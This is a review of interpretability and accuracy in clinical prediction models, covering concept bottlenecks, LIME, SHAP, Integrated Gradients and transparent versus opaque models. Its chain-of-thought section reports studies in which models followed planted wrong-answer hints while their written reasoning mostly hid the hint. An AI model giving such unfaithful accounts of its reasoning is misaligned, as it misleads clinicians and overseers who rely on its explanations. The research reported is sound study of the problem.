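Radiomics, a way of analysing medical images, produces features that are harder to understand and measure than those discussed so far. Software outlines a tumour on a scan and calculates hundreds of numbers that describe its shape, brightness and texture. Developers can build a short score from five of them, in which a texture measure called "grey-level non-uniformity" might add 0.8 to the log-odds. Anyone can calculate the score, and the formula behind each number is public. But a radiologist can't look at the scan and say whether the texture value is right, or explain why it should affect the patient's survival.

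Lipton's definition of decomposability rules out such models because it requires inputs that people can interpret individually, which excludes "highly engineered or anonymous features". The radiomic score could still be simulatable under his definitions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a long survey of the field, treats every simulatable model as decomposable too, so under its definitions the score would be neither. The survey's version suits medicine better, because a doctor who can repeat the arithmetic but can't question the inputs has gained little.

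A feature can also have a clear name while the software that fills in its value is opaque and often wrong. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) grades arthritis on knee X-rays partly from named features, including bone spurs at four places in the joint. The paper measures agreement between the software's spur grades and manual grades with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On 75 test images per place, kappa ranged from 0.58 on the inner side of the thigh bone to 0.10 on the outer side. Kappa for the outer side had been 0.67 on the images used during development, so the developers could not have predicted the failure from their earlier results. A grade such as "moderate" does not show this difference in reliability.

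Developers who work with clinical notes increasingly use language models to extract features, and several 2026 studies have counted the mistakes:

- In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automatic grader marked 78 of 1,664 answers as wrong. A cancer specialist reviewed them and found clinically significant errors in 48, about 3% of all the answers.
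- For *Dementia-R1* (2026), a clinician checked 600 dementia ratings that a language model had taken from notes and found 11 errors (1.8%), some of which were values attached to the wrong date.
- Li, Deslandes and Zhang (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, tested three models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The best filled in 86% of fields correctly across 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, with 185 fields per report.

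The range probably reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the strength of the models. A dementia rating is a number already written down, while many of the ultrasound fields require interpretation. Li and colleagues found that the model handled dates and measurements well, but human experts were better with negation and clinical terms. Negation matters in a pipeline because "no evidence of heart failure" and "heart failure" have opposite effects on the score. The Finnish figure may be too low, since the specialist reviewed only the answers that the grader had rejected.

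Small error rates accumulate when a score uses many features. If each of ten extracted features had a 3% chance of a serious error, independently of the others, about one patient in four would have at least one serious error. Rewording a question can also change the answer. In the Finnish study, 35 pairs of questions with the same meaning received one correct and one incorrect answer, so a developer who edits a prompt may alter some patients' scores without changing any weights.

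*Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026) examined 78 apparent errors by a model that looked for social factors in patients' records. The human annotations or the scoring method caused 23 of them. The model's real errors followed patterns that a reviewer can learn to look for. It tended to report only one event of each kind per record, and it missed facts that had to be inferred from context.

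An opaque extraction step does less damage than an opaque prediction because the doctor can check the extracted value against the patient. The doctor can't see how the language model decided that the 81-year-old woman was confused, but can talk to her and her family. Developers can make the check easier by displaying the sentence that each value came from. The check works only for specific features. K and colleagues' language model gave some of its highest rankings to "what is the patient's medical history?" and a question about physical examination findings. The answer to either could fill a paragraph, which can't be given a single weight.

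K and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers could restrict the answers to numbers and categories. They could then use a simple formula at the end, but might need many more questions and lose some accuracy. Or they could give each question its own small network to turn the answer into a contribution, then add up the contributions. The second design would produce a table like the man's. A doctor would see that his medical history added 0.7, but not which part of the history did so.

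### Concept bottlenecks and hidden information

Some developers build the extraction step and the prediction step into one neural network. One part of the network predicts a set of human-chosen concepts from the raw input, and another part predicts the final result from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its current name.

Researchers tested a two-part neural network on 36,369 knee X-rays from people who had arthritis or were at risk of it. The first part predicted ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the second part used those features to grade the arthritis. The network was about as accurate as an ordinary one. If a radiologist saw that a supposed bone spur was a flaw in the image, she could change that value and the grade would update. Simulated corrections of this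 kind improved accuracy substantially. But the second part was a small neural network with three layers, so a radiologist could read the ten features but would have no table of weights showing how each one affected the grade.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- Independent training teaches each part separately, and the second part learns from the true concepts.
- Sequential training teaches the first part and then trains the second on its predictions.
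- Joint training teaches both parts at once and rewards the network for accurate concepts and for an accurate final grade.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) exposed a weakness of joint training on the knee X-rays by cutting the bottleneck down to a single concept. A model given only the true value of one concept had a typical error of between 0.59 and 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept. The jointly trained network, also restricted to one concept, had an error of between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as good as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten. Its "bone spur" value, for example, must have contained a great deal of information that had nothing to do with bone spurs.

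This is called leakage. It can happen because a network represents a concept as a number, such as 0.83, rather than a yes or no. If any value above 0.5 counts as "yes", the exact value can also carry other information. Joint training encourages this because the extra information makes the final prediction more accurate without making the concept look wrong. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that nobody can then read 0.83 as an 83% chance that the concept is present.

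*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how leakage could harm a patient. Suppose a network recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. During training, the network may pick up hints of spread and store them in the value for aggressiveness. A pathologist who corrects that value then unknowingly erases or alters the hidden information, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the correction.

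One alternative is a "hard" model, which trains the two parts independently and rounds every concept to yes or no before using it. By Parisini and colleagues' definition, a hard model cannot leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) keeps the richer values but adds a training penalty for any information that doesn't belong to the concept. Other models represent each concept with a long list of numbers, which widens the bottleneck. *ShifaMind* (2026), which describes a system that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical notes, warns that this weakens the part a person can inspect.

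Pipelines that use a separate language model for extraction should leak less, because that model is not trained to predict the outcome. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes this argument for a system that detects acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, partly from concepts that a language model finds in clinical notes. The protection is weaker if the answers are free text. For example, an answer about mental status that ends "in a patient who is deteriorating rapidly" gives the final model much more information than whether the patient is confused.

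*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage. It claims that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because experts cannot foresee everything that matters and labelling is expensive, so a network that may use only the listed concepts will be less accurate. It also notes that if the list lacks something important, a model without leakage cannot fully explain the outcome either. The paper proposes allowing some leakage but training the network to predict well after a person has corrected all the concepts, so that corrections still help.

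This is a fair defence of such networks as predictive tools, but it undermines the developers' argument, which requires the named concepts to show how the output arose. If a prediction depends partly on unlisted information, the named concepts explain only part of it, and the doctor cannot tell from the screen how much is missing.

Corrections may also be less safe than Espinosa Zarlenga hoped. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out that a network may have hundreds of concepts and users will correct only a few. The team, which includes Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that correcting a concept can make the prediction worse even when his conditions for harmless leakage hold almost exactly. In their experiments, harm was more common when the list of concepts was less complete. His training method reduced the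 harm once every concept had been corrected, but did not reliably prevent it when only some had been. Adding a penalty for each single correction that made the prediction worse substantially reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

A doctor who corrects "confused" to "not confused" for the 81-year-old woman would be making this kind of partial correction. If the software is a concept bottleneck model, its developer needs to test the effect of correcting one or two concepts, as well as all of them. With yes-or-no features and an additive formula, the doctor can work out the effect herself, because the total changes by the amount printed in the row for confusion.

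## How fine-tuned models are explained after the fact

If the 81-year-old woman's 24% comes from a fine-tuned network, her doctor has only a note and a percentage, with no rows of features to correct. The developers' third premise is that such a model doesn't show how it reaches its output, and that post-hoc explanation doesn't fix this. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second depends on the explanation method and on whether the reader is treating a patient or building the model.

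### Why nobody can read the weights

The table for the man of 78 included a weight for fast breathing, but a network has no such number. To estimate the risk of the 81-year-old woman with pneumonia, it breaks her admission note into words and word fragments and turns each into a list of several hundred numbers. Each layer then recalculates every list, mixing in numbers from the other words, so "confused" has a different list in "newly confused" than in "not confused". After a dozen or more layers, a final step turns the result into a probability. Nearly every weight is used in the calculation for every note, whether the patient has pneumonia or a broken hip.

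The effect of "confused" therefore depends on the rest of the note, and nobody can look it up. The position of a weight in the network has no fixed meaning either. Reordering the units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but doesn't change the outputs. Comparing the network before and after fine-tuning doesn't help much, because fine-tuning usually makes small changes to a very large number of weights. CLMBR-T-Base, the health-record network that Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) set out to explain in *X-FEMR*, has 141 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

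### Heat maps

The most familiar post-hoc explanation is a heat map, such as a red patch over one lung on an X-ray or highlighted words in an admission note.

Some heat maps show attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word draws on the others inside the network. These were the highlights that clinicians in Hou and Wang's survey found least reasonable. Others use gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would move if one input number changed very slightly. A single gradient can mislead, because an output that is already close to 100% hardly responds to a small change in even the most important word. A widely used method, Integrated Gradients, gets round this by starting from a blank input, moving to the real one in small steps and adding up the gradients along the way:

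IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the network's output, x is the real input, b is the blank one, and α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (real). The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real and blank inputs. If the network gave the woman's note 24% and a blank note 5%, the scores for all her words would total 19 percentage points.

Early tests of heat maps on images were discouraging. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. Heat maps that reflect what the network learned should then change completely, but those from some popular methods hardly changed. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven kinds of heat map with radiologists' own markings. All seven were worse than a human benchmark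 at locating abnormalities, and the best of them fell furthest behind on small or irregular abnormalities. The second result is harder to interpret, because a heat map that misses the abnormality may accurately show that the network relied on something else.

### LIME

To explain one prediction, LIME makes several hundred copies of the note with random words missing, runs the network on each copy and records the outputs. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original:

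output ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if a word is present in the copy and 0 if it is missing, and each w is that word's score. The formula approximates the network only for text close to this note.

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, tested LIME on a network that they had fine-tuned to predict from discharge summaries whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. They used 467 summaries of patients with kidney stones. For 20 patients, they deleted the ten words that LIME ranked highest, one at a time. The network's confidence usually fell sharply after the first word or two, much more than when they deleted random words, and barely changed after the third or fourth. A doctor who read all ten words would therefore give weight to several that contributed almost nothing.

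Those lists included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". The network may really have relied on these tokens, though Miok and colleagues regard their presence as a weakness of LIME. Hospital notes released for research often have underscores in place of names and dates, and *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* found components in similar networks that responded to such traces. Deleting only the underscores and running the network again would test whether it relied on them.

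For their last test, Miok and colleagues wrote a short note about an invented patient with diabetes and chest pain, and made 500 copies with words missing. The network predicted a more than 75% chance of a long stay for 86 of them (17%), including one that began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease". LIME fits its formula to copies like these. No doctor writes such notes, so the explanation partly describes how the network handles text it will never receive in use. The researchers don't give the network's output for the intact note, so it is unclear how surprising the 17% is. They also warn that LIME's random deletions can produce different rankings when it is run twice on the same note, but they did not measure how often this happens.

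### Shapley values and the two-word problem

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The players here are the words in a note, and the winnings are the difference between the output with all the words and the output with none. Imagine adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the output changes when a particular word arrives. The average of those changes is the word's Shapley value. For word i in a note of n words, the formula is:

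φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every group of words S that leaves out word i. Here |S| is the number of words in the group, and f(S) is the output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Suppose a network estimates a patient's chance of dying within a year. It gives 0.9 if the note contains "hospice" or "palliative" and 0.1 if it contains neither, and this patient's note contains both. The two words can be added in two orders. If "hospice" is added first, the output rises from 0.1 to 0.9, a change of 0.8. If it is added second, the output is already 0.9 and doesn't change. The average change is 0.4, so "hospice" gets a score of 0.4. "Palliative" also gets 0.4 by the same calculation, and the two scores add up to the full 0.8 increase.

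Suppose the doctor sees that "hospice" is in the note only because the patient's wife died in one. If she treats the scores like rows in a pipeline's table, she will subtract 0.4 and conclude that the risk should be 0.5, but the network would still give 0.9 without that word. If she instead deletes each word separately, the risk stays at 0.9 both times, so she might conclude that neither word matters, although together they account for the whole result.

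The software has calculated the scores correctly. The trouble is that networks that behave very differently can produce the same scores:

| Words in the note | Network where either word is enough | Network where each word adds 0.4 | Network that needs both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One of them | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For a note with both words, each word has a Shapley value of 0.4 in all three networks. The doctor's subtraction is correct only for the middle network, which is additive.

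The number of groups doubles with every extra word, so for real notes the software has to work from a sample of the groups. It also has to give the network something in place of a missing word or blood result, such as a blank or an average value, and the choice can change the scores.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The software tries alterations until the predicted risk falls below some threshold, then displays a small alteration that worked. For the patient above, the explanation would be that the predicted risk would be 10% if both "hospice" and "palliative" were removed. Anyone with access to the network can check this by running it again, and the statement is true however complicated the network is. The Court of Justice suggested an explanation of this kind in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

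A counterfactual explanation shows exactly how one change to a patient's data would alter the model's prediction. Dozens of other changes might also lower the predicted risk, but a doctor who is shown only one can't tell what the rest are. Some will be useless to her, such as making the patient ten years younger.

Counterfactuals are less reliable when a language model writes its own than when separate software searches for them. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared the two approaches on matching database records, not on medical tasks. When the explanations proposed changes to whole fields of a record, 82–100% of those from separate or hybrid methods changed the model's answer, compared with 63–81% of those the models wrote themselves.

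### Tests on clinical networks

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of the recent comparisons. The researchers trained three kinds of network on hospital records to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They then explained about 1,000 predictions for each task. They considered an explanation good if removing the parts of the record it ranked as important changed the output a lot, and removing the parts it ranked as unimportant changed it very little. They also scored random highlighting to check whether each method did better than chance.

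Integrated Gradients and SHAP beat random highlighting in all nine combinations. LIME and DeepLIFT, a faster relative of Integrated Gradients, each did worse than random highlighting in three. The most faithful method overall combined attention weights with gradients. It works only on networks that use attention, and it beat random highlighting in all six combinations it applied to. Attention weights may therefore be useful for explaining predictions, even though clinicians disliked highlights based on the weights alone.

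Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 with SHAP. They call this infeasible, though a single audit before a product goes on sale might justify the time.

An explanation method that works on one network may fail on another, even with the same data. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) examined two networks that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. One was an ordinary classifier. The other received the transcript inside a sentence about the patient's diagnosis and filled a gap in that sentence with a word such as "healthy" or "dementia". The second network was slightly more accurate (83% against 81%) on 48 test transcripts, averaged over five training runs.

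The researchers used Integrated Gradients to find the words that pushed each network towards predicting dementia. They masked those words, then restored them and measured whether the estimated probability of dementia rose again. Restoring a fifth of the words raised the probability by about 8 percentage points in the ordinary classifier but lowered it by nearly 4 in the gap-filling network. The gap-filling network was the more accurate of the two, but its explanations were less faithful, because the words highlighted as evidence for dementia had the opposite effect.

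For the gap-filling network, words that counted towards dementia included "reach" and "cookies", which come from the picture that people were describing. "Uh" counted against it, although hesitation can be a sign of cognitive decline. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde explained the same network with SHAP, the results agreed with Integrated Gradients on the direction of only 11 of the 20 words they compared, and guessing would give about ten. The disagreement may partly be because the SHAP scores covered one training run and the Integrated Gradients scores averaged five.

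Some researchers who study health-record networks skip this kind of test and judge whether the explanation makes medical sense. Huang and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to imitate CLMBR-T-Base and applied SHAP to the imitation. When they scored the imitation on transfers to intensive care, it found only a quarter of the positive cases, and they acknowledge a mismatch between the two networks. About 30% of the events highlighted by the explanations matched established predictors such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers consider this good alignment with clinical knowledge, although most of the highlighted events did not match.

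*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) uses Integrated Gradients to rank the inputs to a network that predicts whether a patient's asthma will get worse. The highest-ranked inputs included asthma severity codes and frequent use of reliever inhalers, as a specialist would expect. Du and colleagues caution that a blood test's score may partly reflect why a doctor ordered it, because hospitals order some tests mainly for sicker patients.

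*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) calls an explanation's agreement with medical knowledge plausibility, not faithfulness. If a network relies on something medically irrelevant, a faithful explanation would show this and therefore score badly on plausibility.

### Written rationales

A separate model wrote the rationales in Hou and Wang's survey. Chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out its own reasoning before it answers, is more promising. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to sort 1,000 papers on the technique. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the main argument depended on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model worked.

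Several 2026 studies tested this on medical exam questions, mostly with general language models, not networks fine-tuned for one clinical prediction:

- Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They blanked out, one at a time, the passages that each reasoning step quoted from the question. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.
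- Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to name the clinical facts behind their answers to 150 questions, then removed each fact in turn. About 23% of the removals changed the answer. The figure was 21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones.
- Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the questions given to 14 models, for example by reversing the severity of a condition. After 73% of the clinically meaningful edits, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not mention the new detail.

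The first two results look worse than they are because an exam question often contains several clues to one diagnosis. A model could use all of them and still give the same answer when one is removed, which is also why deleting "hospice" changed nothing. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound. Bolla and colleagues call it a paradox that correct answers seem less faithful than wrong ones. Redundant clues may partly explain this, since the easiest questions probably contain the most clues.

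Xu and colleagues checked the models' reasoning as well as their answers. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", and the model's reasoning still discussed the acute form. But two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable, and some of the new details may not have been worth mentioning. More tellingly, the models were about as accurate when their written reasoning was corrupted or left out. Most of the models were small, and the rate of unnoticed edits varied from 26% to 96% among them.

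Tests with misleading hints give stronger evidence. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose that option 74–85% of the time. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it about half the time. A colleague's mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter could have a similar effect, and the doctor would read a fluent argument for the mistake without learning where it came from.

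Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but does not prove it unfaithful. In their experiments, which used reasoning puzzles rather than medical cases, models mentioned hints far more often when they had more room to write, in some settings up to 90% of the time. This fairly corrects the harshest readings of the evidence, but it is less reassuring for the doctor with the referral letter, because the missing fact is the one she needs. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use written reasoning to communicate and to monitor models, but testing its faithfulness before relying on it as an explanation.

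### The case against post-hoc explanation, and the reply

Rudin (2018) argues more generally in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation simpler than the network must differ from it somewhere. If the explanation matched the network perfectly, the hospital could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the network for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

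Rudin's argument works well against explanations that imitate the whole network, such as the second network that Huang and colleagues trained, but less well against narrower ones. The statement that the predicted risk would be 10% without "hospice" and "palliative" is much simpler than the network and exactly true of it, so an explanation can be partial without being false. Rudin's objection still holds to the extent that the doctor can't tell how much a partial explanation leaves out.

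Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, concentrate on decisions about individual patients. In one example, a heat map for suspected pneumonia highlights part of a lung but doesn't show whether the network responded to the cloudy patch that suggests infection, the outline of the heart, or some texture that no radiologist would use. A doctor is likely to assume it was the cloudy patch. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation, on the developers' own data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to make a system safe, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, add that a substantial share of the AI devices cleared by the FDA use opaque models, so requiring explanations would in practice mean requiring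 post-hoc methods.

Developers of feature pipelines often cite Rudin and Ghassemi's group together, but the two propose different remedies. Rudin calls for models that people can read, while Ghassemi and colleagues call for models that have been tested. A fine-tuned network could meet the testing requirement, so their paper supports the third premise but not the developers' conclusion.

The best reply to both is that an explanation can be imperfect and still expose a flaw. A developer who finds underscores near the top of LIME's lists has good reason to suspect that the network relies on a quirk of the data, and can test this on thousands of notes. If the suspicion is wrong, she has lost only an afternoon's work. The words "reach" and "cookies" similarly suggest that a dementia detector may not work when people describe a different picture. A doctor on a ward round can't run such tests, because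 she has only one patient to go on and no time.

Developers can also measure faithfulness, as Fan and colleagues did, and discard methods that do no better than chance. But these measurements are averages, so the doctor cannot conclude from Integrated Gradients beating random highlighting in all nine combinations that the highlighted words in this woman's note are the right ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on substitute measures that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. A test that deletes one word at a time would reject the Shapley values for "hospice" and "palliative", although they are correct by their own definition.

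The second half of the premise therefore holds for a doctor who wants to know why a particular patient got a particular result. It goes too far if it means that post-hoc methods are useless, because they help developers find faults. Whether they also help doctors, despite their defects, has to be tested in experiments with clinicians.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers have also tried to study the network's internal calculations directly. One simple method, probing, trains a small classifier on the lists of numbers inside a network to see what information they contain. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used a probe to recover the diagnosis from the position where the gap-filling network predicts its word. It scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.47 when they shuffled the diagnoses. This shows that the network had gathered the information at that position, but not which of the person's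 words it came from.

More ambitious methods trace the steps of a model's calculation. Barez and colleagues describe a study that traced how a language model added 36 and 59. The trace showed that the model combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When the researchers prompted the model to explain its answer, its output gave the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Such tracing can reveal that a written rationale is incomplete when reading the rationale alone could not.

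*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* reports the most relevant result in medicine, a false alarm corrected by suppressing internal components. Repairs of this kind come closest to what Caruana's team could do by setting the asthma term to zero. But anyone who opened the additive model could see the asthma term, while finding the faulty components takes specialist tools, and the network may contain others that nobody has found.

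Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, review the field and find that it has had little practical effect so far. Much of the work uses small models and simplified tasks, and simpler techniques such as rewording the instructions often control a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods do. Most of these methods also need the network's weights, which companies with proprietary models rarely share. This is less of an obstacle for developers who have fine-tuned a downloadable model, because they have its weights. For them, as of late 2026, methods that examine a model's internals are a useful addition to the search for faults.

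After-the-fact explanation methods have not given doctors a replacement for the short table that a feature-based model provides. Orgad and colleagues identify translating internal signals into meaningful concepts as a critical bottleneck. In their example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, and she can't learn that from a list of the pixels or components that were active.

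## Whether transparent models predict less accurately

The developers' fourth premise is that the feature pipeline is almost as accurate as a network. A doctor who can correct a row in a table may still be worse off if a network would have identified many more of the patients in danger. The difference in accuracy depends mostly on the data. It is usually small for a table of blood results and diagnoses, but it can be large when a model has to learn from years of records, and networks have their clearest advantage on images.

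### Tables of measurements and diagnoses

In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies in which researchers had predicted a yes-or-no outcome both with logistic regression and with machine-learning methods such as neural networks and random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the two approaches had the same AUC on average. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning had a higher AUC on average, by a margin equivalent to about 0.81 versus 0.75.

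Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that tabular clinical data tend to suit logistic regression, because they usually cover a modest number of patients, contain errors and gaps, and have a few variables with fairly simple effects. A flexible model can fit noise in such data as if it were a real pattern. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which random forests could need more than twenty times as many events per variable as logistic regression. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict when reopening a blocked artery will not help a stroke patient. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83, ranging from 0.78 to 0.87, while machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 and varied more, from 0.65 to 0.98.

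Machine learning has improved since the studies in the 2019 review. Boosted trees are now a standard choice for data in tables, and the newest alternatives are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on millions of artificial tables. They use a hospital's past patients as examples to predict a new patient's risk without further training. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared a leading one, TabPFN, with twelve established methods on twelve clinical tasks. TabPFN beat the best established method on two tasks and lost on ten, and most of the gaps were within 0.02. The best established method on every task combined many trees, so logistic regression never came first.

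In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a later version, TabPFN-3, did slightly better than boosted trees on diabetes and heart disease data but about 0.03 worse on two intensive-care databases. These comparisons are mostly between opaque models, but the premise is about readable ones.

Four other papers report results for logistic regression itself. *Interpretable machine learning for prognostic prediction in critically ill patients* covers people with coronary artery disease, *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026) covers surgery, and *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN* covers a small group of patients. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reproduces scores from EHRSHOT, a public benchmark of health records from Stanford. The AUCs were:

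| Prediction | Logistic regression | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 28 days in intensive care | 0.848 | 0.859 (random forest) |
| Outcome of surgery | 0.81–0.82 | 0.849 (boosted trees) |
| Cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease | 0.728 | 0.822 (TabPFN) |
| Intensive care, long stay or readmission (average) | 0.719 | 0.824 (health-record network) |
| First diagnosis of a disease (average) | 0.749 | 0.719 (boosted trees) |

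Much of the Parkinson's gap may be due to chance, because the scores varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between test groups. The last two rows come from the same benchmark. The health-record network is CLMBR, which Huang and colleagues tried to explain with SHAP. It predicted hospital events much better than logistic regression did, but it was worse at predicting new diagnoses, where it scored 0.707. For coeliac disease it scored 0.557, hardly better than chance, while logistic regression scored 0.758.

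Logistic regression is the simplest of the readable models. On a leaderboard of general tabular datasets in *TabAbax* (2026), the best linear models won only 29% of their pairings with other models, while CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, won 56%. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model with a term for every pair of features. It ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods on 300 general datasets. The model was less accurate without the pair terms, but 30 features produce 435 of them, far too many for a doctor to read at the bedside.

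### Why a simple model is often among the best

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, offers a mathematical reason for expecting simple models to do well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The collection of nearly best models is the Rashomon set:

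{ f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here L(f) is the error of model f, L* is the lowest error any model achieves, and ε is the extra error the user will tolerate. If the best model misclassifies 20% of patients and a hospital would accept 21%, every model with an error of 21% or less belongs to the set.

Rudin's argument starts from noise, meaning that two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and no model can predict the difference. A complex model that fits this noise in the training data will do worse on new patients, so developers have to use simpler kinds of model, among which a larger share perform about equally well. A large set of good models, called a large Rashomon set, probably includes some very simple ones, because a smooth curve can often replace a complicated one with hardly any loss of accuracy. Rudin concludes that when the Rashomon set is large, there is generally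 no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

She learned this while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could comment on the regression, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data and so improve the predictions.

The argument shows that a good simple model probably exists, but that model may not be logistic regression. Rudin counts any model that fits on a sheet of paper as simple, including additive models and carefully optimised decision trees. A developer who tries only logistic regression, and finds that it scores 0.03 lower than boosted trees on surgical patients, may overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model.

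The argument also requires that the outcome be noisy and that simple models be able to approximate the complex ones. Rudin accepts that the first condition fails for images and language, where very large networks dominate. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the answer involves little chance. Her further claim that networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems because they can't is too strong for medicine, where the second condition can also fail. If the useful information lies in the order and timing of thousands of events, a short formula based on ten features may be unable to use it.

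### Long health records

A patient's record may contain years of dated diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, which a developer has to condense before a simple model can use them. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) grouped the diagnoses and drugs in EHRSHOT into 388 categories and counted each patient's entries in each category, separately for the past year and for all earlier years. They used boosted trees or TabPFN to make predictions from the resulting 776 counts, and compared this approach with CLMBR and with a system in which one language model summarises the record and a smaller one predicts the outcome from the summary.

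On each patient's earliest prediction, the counts had the best AUC on five of eight tasks and the summaries on three. CLMBR had the best AUC on none, although it was trained to use the sequence of events, which counts discard. Gao and colleagues recommend counts partly because they are interpretable, but only the inputs are, and the researchers used SHAP to find out which counts mattered.

Larger networks have done much better. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), a network with 2.4 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.950 for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, compared with 0.915 for the better of two boosted-tree models. For liver cancer the figures were 0.931 and 0.743. With each model set to raise false alarms for only 1% of people without acute coronary syndrome, the network would have flagged 590 of every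 1,000 cases and the boosted trees 436. A readable model might well have flagged even fewer.

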